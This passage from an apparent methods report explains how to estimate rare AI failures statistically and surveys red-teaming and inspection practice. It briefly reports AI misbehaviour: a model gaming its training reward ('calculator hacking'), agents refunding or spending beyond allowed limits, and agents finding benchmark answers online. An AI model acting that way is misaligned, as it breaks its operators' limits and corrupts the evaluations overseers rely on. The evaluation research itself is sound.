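The formula's most serious fault is that it uses one λ for every problem. Suppose an interface has 100 problems, half with a detection probability of 0.6 and half with 0.02. The mean is 0.31, as in Nielsen and Landauer's data. Five users would find 99% of the easy problems but less than 10% of the hard ones, or about 54% overall. The formula predicts 84% when λ is set to the mean.

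| Users | Predicted from the mean λ | Actually found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 63% |
| 50 | 100% | 82% |

The error is always an overestimate of how many problems users will find. Easy problems raise the mean detection rate, but once someone has found them, later users can find new problems only among the hard ones, for which the mean is too high.

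Estimating *N* from the first two users doesn't help. In this example, one user finds 31 problems on average and two find 44 between them, which gives λ = 0.58 and *N* = 53. After five users, the team would have found 54 problems and would conclude that it had found them all, even though 46 remained.

Nielsen and Landauer's own data show signs of this. In the test of the office suite, 76 of the 145 problems affected only one of the 15 users. That is about five per user, so the last user tested would have added about five new problems on average, while the fitted formula predicts about three. In a 2004 study by Law and Hvannberg, 17 inspections found 88 problems, 41 of them only once. The simple formula implies that 11 inspections would find 80% of the problems. A model that lets the detection probability vary estimates that it would take 56, with a 90% confidence interval from 37 to 165.

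Missing the problems that are hard to find matters less if they are also harmless. Nielsen and Landauer cite a study in which users revealed severe problems much sooner than minor ones, but in the music store some serious obstacles first appeared late in testing. There is no reason to expect an AI system's worst failures to be common. Developers have usually removed the bad behaviour that appears often, so what remains tends to be rare.

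### Test runs for rare failures

For a single AI failure, the detection probability of one run is the rate *p* at which the failure occurs, assuming that the grader always recognises it. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in one of every 100 conversations, and 2,995 runs for one that occurs in one of every 1,000. A failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs.

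These numbers are minimums. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the number of runs needed rises from 2,995 to 3,744. If the assistant has ten unrelated failure modes that each occur once in 1,000 conversations, 2,995 runs have only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of showing all ten. Seeing a failure once is also not enough to estimate accurately how often it occurs.

Experts can reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure by making it more likely to occur. If a red-teamer has a 30% chance of provoking a certain failure in each session, nine sessions give a better than 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but they don't measure how often customers will encounter it.

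Tests often find no failures. The same equation then gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the airline can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That would still allow up to 100 failures in a month with 100,000 conversations.

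In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If none of them succeeds against a model, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to 7% of what they were, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 77% of what they were, so a clean result does little to distinguish those rates.

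Kaur applies the same calculation to red teaming. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. In the 0.1% case, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its attack success rate. These figures are illustrative. Measuring real ones would require trying the same red-teamers on models known to be safe and unsafe, for example by planting failures as *AuditBench* did.

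### When test prompts resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the airline generates 3,000 test prompts by filling 30 templates with 100 city names each. If each template fails for every city or for none, the airline has made only 30 independent observations, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% instead of 0.1%.

Results from similar test runs are usually partly correlated, so they give less information than the same number of independent runs. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers,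 20 per prompt on average. With a correlation of 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), which here makes them about 2.4 times as wide.

The correction for correlated results depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A team therefore can't measure the correlation for common mistakes and assume that it also holds for a rare leak of personal data. If the test produced no leaks, the team can't calculate their correlation. The cautious choice is to use the number of distinct situations tested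 as the sample size, rather than the number of prompts.

Running the same prompt many times can reveal failures that appear only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely output, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of that 74% may be false alarms, because an automated judge scored the answers. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer even if none had.

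Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. A precise estimate from ten thousand runs of one wording can therefore be badly misleading about the request in general. A team looking for unknown failures will usually learn more by spreading its runs over many different prompts.

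### Estimating what remains unseen

The rule of three applies to one kind of failure, but a team deciding whether to launch also wants to know how likely users are to encounter a kind the team has never seen. Capture-recapture estimates how many unseen kinds exist. The chance of encountering one is more useful for the launch decision, because ten faults that almost nobody encounters do less harm than one that affects every customer.

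The standard way to estimate this chance is the Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the airline examines 2,000 conversations, and 12 of them each contain a failure mode that appears in no other conversation. If any of those 12 had come last, it would have revealed a new failure mode. The chance that the next conversation will reveal one is therefore about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The method doesn't require knowing how many failure modes there are or assuming that they are equally common.

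Marcel Böhme brought this reasoning to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats kinds of program behaviour as species and a testing campaign as an expedition to discover them. He applied it mainly to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to make software crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that the estimate applies only to the source of the inputs. If a fuzzer produced them, the estimate is the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal a new bug. To get an estimate that applies to customers, the airline has to sample customers' conversations.

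Despite that paper's title, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true chance 28%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the samples. The estimate also applies only to the version tested. Once developers fix the Brazilian traffic website's registration page, for example, the users who got stuck there may run into new problems further on, so the count has to start again.

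Teams also tend to check their results repeatedly and stop when the numbers look good, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound on the chance of a new failure mode that remains valid whenever the team stops. To show that this chance is below 10%, the team tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each run that no new failure mode will appear. In the simplest version, a run without a new failure mode multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and a run with one multiplies it by 0.1. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, these bets make no money on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the team can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

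If no new failures appear, this takes 32 runs, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. But a streak of new failures early on would nearly bankrupt the gambler, so the actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues estimated the chance that another session would show a new category of failure, using about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents in which a language model had identified 538 categories. The chance was about 15% at first, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that it had fallen below 10%. About that many sessions are needed to catch a single failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Yet almost one session in ten could still have gone wrong in a new way, because hundreds of individually rare failures can add up to a substantial risk.

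The result depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. With 538 categories and at most 1,033 failed sessions, many failures were bound to count as new. Broader categories would have allowed testing to stop sooner without making the agents any safer. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it, which at least ties the definition to what developers can do. Their bound also ignores severity, so even a disastrous failure barely affects it if it occurs once in a million sessions.

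### Forecasting from near misses

A test set with no failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict what will happen with far more queries than anyone has tested. For each query, they measure the probability *p* that the model will produce the unwanted output, which can be well above zero even if the model behaved correctly when tested. They then convert it to a score:

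ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues rank the queries by score and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line on this plot. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it, so they can use 1,000 test queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 100,000 would be.

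They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a company building on a commercial model doesn't have.

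Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models tested. One possible cause is that a rare kind of prompt is missing from a small test set but appears among the many prompts of real use, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts. This would be the same mistake as predicting the hard usability problems from the easy ones. To improve the forecasts, they trained the model itself so that its risks follow the line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14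 and 60 in their two main experiments.

A company with an existing product can avoid some of this extrapolation by testing on a very large sample of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response. They predicted that any new kind of misaligned behaviour in the new model would occur at a rate below about 0.003%. By the rule of three, supporting such a claim takes around 100,000 independent conversations with no cases.

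For known kinds of misbehaviour, the rates Williams and colleagues predicted were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

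## How do experts inspect an AI system, and what do they find?

The specialists who inspected HP-VUE could, in principle, open every window and menu. An expert inspecting an AI assistant often starts with an empty text box where customers can type anything, so she must decide which situations to test. The assistant's answers to the same question also vary, so asking it once is not enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs one time in ten, she would have to ask the question 29 times, which leaves less time for other questions.

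These properties also make some usual design principles hard to apply. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, point out that AI products routinely violate two of them, consistency and error prevention. Autocomplete may suggest different words after an update, and a search engine may give two people different results. An inspector who applied these two principles strictly would report the same two problems in almost every AI product.

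### Design principles for AI products

Amershi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, therefore wrote a list for AI. They collected 168 recommendations from companies, the press and academic papers, and reduced them to 18 guidelines. Some cover first use, such as making clear what the system can do and how often it may be wrong. Others cover the interaction itself, recovery from errors, and changes over months of use. The team dropped several recommendations because evaluators could rarely tell from an interface whether a product followed them, so the list is limited to faults that an inspector has some chance of seeing.

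In the main trial, 49 practitioners with experience in interface design or research examined 20 popular products, including navigation apps, email programs and voice assistants. Each spent roughly an hour on one product, looking for places where it followed or broke each guideline. They reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one, or about 14 violations per product and nearly six per evaluator. One of the most frequently broken guidelines was to make clear why the system did what it did. For example, shops and music services often gave no reason for a recommendation.

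The trial tested the guidelines rather than the products, so it provides little evidence about thoroughness or validity. The researchers asked participants for examples of every guideline, paid extra for screenshots and did not check the violations against users' experience. Two or three people examined each product, yet the researchers removed only 55 duplicates. This small overlap is not clear evidence of the evaluator effect, because participants only had to supply examples and had no reason to choose the same ones.

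Inspectors chose "does not apply" most often for voice assistants, the products in the trial most like today's chatbots. The list suits products in which AI is one feature among many, and none of the 18 guidelines covers whether the system's answers are true. An inspector using it on the airline assistant would check whether customers can tell that a quoted fee may be wrong, but she would need the price list to find out whether it is wrong.

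Product teams also use such lists before there is anything to inspect. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page now offers them a workbook for deciding, at the planning stage, which of the 18 guidelines to apply. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) studied users of a similar resource, Google's People + AI Guidebook. Practitioners used it to teach colleagues and to communicate across departments, but wanted more help choosing the right problem to solve. An inspection of a finished assistant might find many faults without anyone asking whether customers wanted an assistant for that task.

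### A walkthrough of a refund request

A cognitive walkthrough needs more adaptation than a list of principles does, because its analysts normally know how the program will respond to each correct action. As an invented example, suppose the airline has cancelled a flight and a customer who rarely flies wants a refund. The analysts might write down the following steps and difficulties.

| Step | What the customer must do | Predicted difficulty |
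|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for a refund | Nothing on the screen shows that the assistant can issue refunds, so she may ask only about the next flight |
| 2 | Enter her booking code | Her email contains a booking code and a longer ticket number, and she may copy the wrong one |
| 3 | Choose money instead of a voucher | The assistant offers both in some conversations and only the voucher in others |
| 4 | Confirm, and check that the refund went through | The assistant may write that the refund is complete when the airline's records contain no refund |

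Step 1 fails the question of whether the customer will notice that the correct action is available, and step 2 fails the question of whether she will connect the action with the effect she wants. Step 4 passes all four traditional questions because the customer sees a clear sign of progress. Analysts who ask only those questions are assuming that the program's feedback is accurate. With an AI system, analysts should also ask how the customer would find out if the reply were false.

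Step 3 can go several ways, so the analysts have to run the conversation repeatedly and follow different kinds of reply. Three kinds of reply at each of four steps would give 81 possible conversations, so in practice they would follow only the most common replies and the most harmful ones.

The analysts can check their predictions about steps 3 and 4 without recruiting customers, by running the conversation a hundred times and comparing the transcripts with the refund records. Their predictions about steps 1 and 2 concern what customers will notice and understand, so they can only check those by watching customers try the steps.

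### How companies organise expert red teaming

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company recruits outside experts to look for failures. OpenAI staff first decide which harms to focus on, who might suffer them and who might cause them, and then choose experts to match. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. Misleading pictures and social bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

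The company next decides which version the experts will see and through which interface. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. The released product shows what customers experience, but they are already using it by then. Direct access to the model lets experts use a program to run many prompts, while the consumer product keeps their testing closer to ordinary use. A special testing interface can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps when answers vary.

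Experts usually record the full exchange, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. Usability researchers decide whether a reported problem is real by observing users, whereas OpenAI's staff rely largely on the company's own policies. An output they dismiss as a false alarm could therefore count as a real problem after a policy change.

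While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI's first model to converse directly in speech, red-teamers noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Few people would have thought to write a test for this beforehand. OpenAI later built an automated evaluation that detects departures from the approved voices. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 generate more prompts like the experts' and used a classifier to check whether the system handled them properly. Such tests are cheap to repeat on each new version, which spreads the high cost of the experts' time, but they mostly cover variations on what the experts have already found.

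Microsoft's red team has worked on a wider range of products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts with a harm that could happen where the product is used, then works backwards to how it might come about. The setting matters because the same model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction. The team also examines the whole product. In one video application, it found an outdated software component with a well-known type of security hole, which an inspection of the model alone would have missed.

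Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models. A benchmark measures harms that people have already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can reveal new kinds of harm and risks specific to one product. Microsoft built an open-source tool called PyRIT to help with the repetitive parts, such as producing variations of a prompt and scoring simple outputs, but people still choose which risks to investigate and judge the difficult cases.

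The team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer to such a person is probably worse than the same answer to someone who worked to get it, yet most research assumes an attacker. The team also tested an image generator for gender bias by requesting scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. That is enough to reveal a strong bias, such as nearly all the bosses being men, but not a slight one, because the margin of error around an even split is about 14 percentage points.

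According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team that sees a single harmful answer still doesn't know how often the prompt or similar ones would produce it, why it happened, or whether everyone would consider it harmful. Traditional security holes are usually easier to reproduce and explain. After an expert finds a failure in an AI system, the team therefore often has to repeat the test many times before it can rank that failure against others.

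Both companies describe their own practice without a comparison group, so their papers are much better evidence of how red teaming is done than of whether it is effective. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases and research and found no settled definition of the term. They consider red teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a bank of questions to guide the people who run an exercise.

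### 139 findings in two days

An exercise in October 2024 provides rare figures for the yield of expert red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held it at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days testing several AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama and a generator of video avatars. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The yield was therefore:

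139 / (40 people × 2 days) = about 1.7 findings per person-day

The specialists at Hewlett-Packard found about 24 problems per eight-hour day, 14 times as many as the red-teamers. But half of those problems were trivial, and the specialists only had to notice them, whereas the red-teamers had to produce a forbidden behaviour in systems whose developers had tried to prevent it.

The figure of 1.7 also leaves out the work of selecting the experts, organising the event and checking the findings, all of which should be counted. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) described an online qualifying round, open to anyone in the United States, which participants had to pass before the event. If 400 people, a number chosen only for illustration, had each spent half a day on that round, the yield would fall to 139/280, or 0.5 per person-day.

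Several of the 139 methods may also exploit the same weakness and so count as one failure mode. If three methods shared each weakness on average, the 139 would amount to about 46 failure modes, or 0.6 per person-day at the event.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions because NIST never published the report, as a participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. The figures show that a group of selected experts can produce many findings quickly, but not how many of those findings were severe, repeatable or distinct.

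### Do checklists help experts find more?

An unaided expert finds only the failures she thinks to look for. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) presents CheckList, a method for broadening that search in language software. The tester works through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, and considers three kinds of test for each. The first uses simple cases with an obvious right answer. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one person's name with another. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding praise to a review should not make a program rate it as more negative.

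Ribeiro and colleagues used the method on commercial programs that classify text as positive or negative. The programs misclassified almost every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", although the companies tested them regularly and received bug reports from customers.

The researchers tested whether the list itself helps by giving 18 people with training in language technology two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list plus templates for generating many similar cases. All 18 used only the first kind of test to save time.

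| Average per person | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list found two and a half times as many bugs worth fixing as the unaided group. Some of the gain came from writing more tests, but a larger share of their tests also revealed such a bug (54%, compared with 38%). The templates added only 0.7 bugs per person, which could easily be chance with six people in each group. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, but someone who had written none of the tests also rated them and reached nearly identical totals.

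The experiment didn't measure false alarms, since nobody checked whether real users type such sentences or suffer from the mistakes. The model is also several generations old, but the main effect probably still applies because it depended on people's attention rather than on the model. People without a list looked in fewer places. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder for an assistant that can discuss anything.

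Experienced teams may benefit too. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial programs, which already had its own specialised tests. The team thought of about 30 new tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. The study had no comparison session without the list, so the team might have found the bugs partly because it spent five hours concentrating on testing and had the researchers' help with the programming.

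### Naming failures from transcripts

Experts can also study failures that have already happened. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task among themselves and exchange messages. Their taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 failure modes into three categories. In the first, the system's design is at fault, for example because an agent's role is unclear. In the second, the agents misunderstand or work against each other. In the third, the result isn't properly checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the full collection contains more than 1,600 transcripts from seven software frameworks.

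To check the categories, three annotators independently labelled 15 transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but 15 transcripts are few for 14 failure modes, some of which must have appeared only once or twice, if at all.

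Agreement was lower in a much larger check with different categories. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using four categories that could overlap. All three chose the same set of categories in 52% of cases, and a version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.57. Kappa was only 0.37 for the category covering repeated or stalled work, presumably because it is hard to say when persistence becomes pointless repetition. The three agreed more often on where a run had gone wrong, all picking the same point in 74% of cases.

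Seeing a list of categories seems to help annotators agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators who could see the list reached 82% agreement on broad categories and 73% on narrow ones. Both figures are higher than in any of the usability studies that Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed with a similar measure, but evaluators in those studies had to find the problems themselves, while these annotators chose from a list. High agreement on labels doesn't show that the annotators would have noticed the same failures without the list, or that the list is complete.

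Some researchers resolve disagreements before publishing their labels. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts divided up the failed runs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure. They marked uncertain labels, settled them by discussion, and then reviewed each other's work. The agreed labels resemble the common list in a heuristic evaluation. This process produces a single usable answer for each run, but the experts can also persuade each other to accept a mistake.

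Reading transcripts can reveal why a system fails, not just how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that the first mistake often mattered less than the failure to correct it. Agents received a correction or new evidence and still kept their old answer, so more rounds of discussion would do little to help. Cemri and colleagues later worked with IBM to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, because a success rate alone did not show developers what to repair.

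The MAST annotators defined a failure as a run that did not achieve its task. By that definition, an agent that books the right flight but exposes another passenger's details has not failed, unless protecting those details was part of the task. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* objects that developers cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 MAST failure modes it is likely to have. They still have to read their own transcripts, or have a language model read them.

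### What expert inspectors tend to overlook

Inspectors find it hard to imagine people unlike themselves. In the trial of the 18 guidelines, one practitioner thought a navigation app could not be biased because it simply gives the fastest route. Another noticed that users could not set their walking speed, so the app was designed as if everyone were healthy. Participants rated the guidelines on social norms and social bias as the least clear. Amershi and colleagues suggest using more diverse evaluators or giving designers special training. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, also treats the choice of participants as a basic question of method.

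Specialised knowledge matters as much as social background. Microsoft's red team has had to bring in outside specialists to assess answers that neither its own members nor language models could judge. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because judging answers takes more knowledge as models improve. An inspector who doesn't recognise a wrong answer will record it as correct, and adding inspectors with the same training will not help much.

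Short inspections also miss failures that develop over weeks. One of the 18 guidelines is to update and adapt a system cautiously, and a participant remarked that this was difficult to assess in a single session. No one reported an example of this guideline being followed or broken for either of the two activity trackers. A short inspection would also miss the case of a customer who stops checking the airline assistant's answers after ten correct ones and then overlooks the first serious error. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that NIST has acknowledged that red teaming cannot directly show what happens in regular use. NIST's evaluation programme therefore includes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions.

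In the CheckList experiment, people without the list tested only about three abilities each, so the list broadened testing of the abilities it covers. It might still draw attention away from anything it leaves out. The Microsoft team went beyond the list, proposing tests for long texts and for sentiment that depends on unstated expectations, but they knew their product well. A newcomer might stop at the end of the list. Ribeiro and colleagues also exclude some problems from the method's scope, including worst-case security failures and errors in the training labels.

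An official list of risks can also be a poor guide. Participants in the NIST exercise had to work from NIST's catalogue of AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for removing terms such as "misinformation" from NIST's framework. If a category is removed, experts who take their assignments from the list will have less reason to look for the failures in it, even though those failures will be no rarer. OpenAI gives its red-teamers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks and specifies the topics when it wants structured tests. A team with only a few days of experts' time could do both, letting the experts explore freely before showing them the list.

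## Can a language model do the expert's inspection?

A language model can look at far more screenshots and read far more transcripts than any group of experts could. If its findings were as good as theirs, the airline could cheaply inspect every screen and every conversation. Researchers have tested models on both tasks and measured whether several models together find more problems than one model alone.

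### Examining an interface

In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4 do a heuristic evaluation of two phone apps, one for renting a flat and one for learning a language. They chose four tasks in each app, such as booking a viewing, and gave the model screenshots of a user doing them.

The researchers needed several attempts to write the prompt. A plain request for a heuristic evaluation mostly produced praise, such as that the icons were intuitive. When they also asked for a reason and a severity rating for each problem, GPT-4 began to report real faults, but only within single screens. They then told it that the screenshots were in order, and split the ten heuristics into two batches because long answers hit the output limit. Every version asked for at least two problems per heuristic, which over ten heuristics and four tasks comes to at least 80 problems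 per app, even if the app had fewer.

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues paid ten freelance designers $30 each to evaluate the same screenshots, with five designers assigned to each app. They then combined the findings of GPT-4, the freelancers and five trained research assistants into a master list for each app. After removing duplicates and everything they judged not to be a problem, they had 133 problems in the rental app and 113 in the language app. GPT-4 had found 73% and 77% of these. The five freelancers together had found 57% and 63%, and one freelancer alone about 18%.

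GPT-4 also raised 95 false alarms across the two apps, compared with 9 from the freelancers. For instance, it flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi symbol as nonstandard. It found just 6 of the 13 problems that appear only when someone compares several screens, while the freelancers found 11.

*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. Three experts had earlier listed 66 problems in P3M, a Brazilian public website with maps and charts about mineral production. The researchers prompted GPT-4o once for each of 20 screenshots of the site. It made 111 reports, of which 43 were duplicates and 27 were false alarms. Of the 41 real problems that remained, only 14 were on the experts' list.

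| | Rental app | Language app | P3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Problems on the reference list | 133 | 113 | 66 |
| Found by the experts | 76 | 71 | 66 |
| Found by the model | 97 (73%) | 87 (77%) | 14 (21%) |
| Model's false alarms | 43 | 52 | 27 |
| Validity of the model's distinct reports | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The two studies roughly agree on validity. Guerino and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 24%, but their total includes duplicates. The rate among distinct reports is 40%.

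The two studies differ far more on thoroughness, partly because of their reference lists. The list that Zhong and colleagues used included GPT-4's own findings, so every real problem that only GPT-4 noticed raised its score and lowered the freelancers'. The P3M list contained only what the experts had found. Adding GPT-4o's 27 new problems would bring that list to 93, and GPT-4o found 44% of those while the experts found 71%.

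The reference list can't explain the whole gap, though. In the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 of the 133 problems and the freelancers found 76, so both must have found at least 97 + 76 − 133 = 40 of the same problems. GPT-4 therefore found at least 53% of the problems the freelancers found, and at least 63% in the language app by the same calculation. In P3M, GPT-4o found only 21% of the problems the experts found.

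Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the evaluators could see. GPT-4 and the freelancers worked from the same sequences of screenshots. The P3M experts, however, had inspected the system itself, while GPT-4o saw only isolated images. GPT-4o did worst on heuristics about control and efficiency, which are hard to judge without using the system. Nine of its 27 false alarms were guesses about behaviour that a still image can't show, such as a lack of feedback when the mouse passes over a button.

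The human evaluators also differed. The freelancers worked alone, and their performance declined from task to task. The P3M experts, two of whom had doctorates in the field, worked together and discussed severity. GPT-4o might have looked better against five tired freelancers. But the loose matching rule helped it. The researchers counted its report of a "dense side menu without clear organization" as a match for the experts' complaint that the filters by region made no sense. A stricter rule would have left fewer than 14 matches.

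Neither study checked the reports against users' experience, so "real" means that researchers accepted the problem. Reviewers can also disagree. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model assessed 16 websites where customers configure a product, and three people reviewed its findings. All three gave the same verdict on only 54.1% of the problems it described.

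GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Current models can operate a browser, which should prevent many of the false alarms about missing feedback. The scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would find.

### Reading transcripts

A team that reads transcripts by hand, as Anthropic advises, can cover only a small sample. Using a model as the reader lets the team cover thousands. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and had GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts using Docent, a tool that checks each transcript against a written question. For each type of behaviour, they started with a simple question, looked at the results and refined it into a step-by-step decision procedure.

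This exposed differences that the scores did not show. Some benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. In simulated airline conversations, agents charged the wrong card, refunded $200 when the instructions allowed $100, and spent $2,010 for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Some agents doing web research came across the benchmark's answers online.

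The reading also revealed that TAU-bench, the airline benchmark, came with an official agent whose prompt included actual test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

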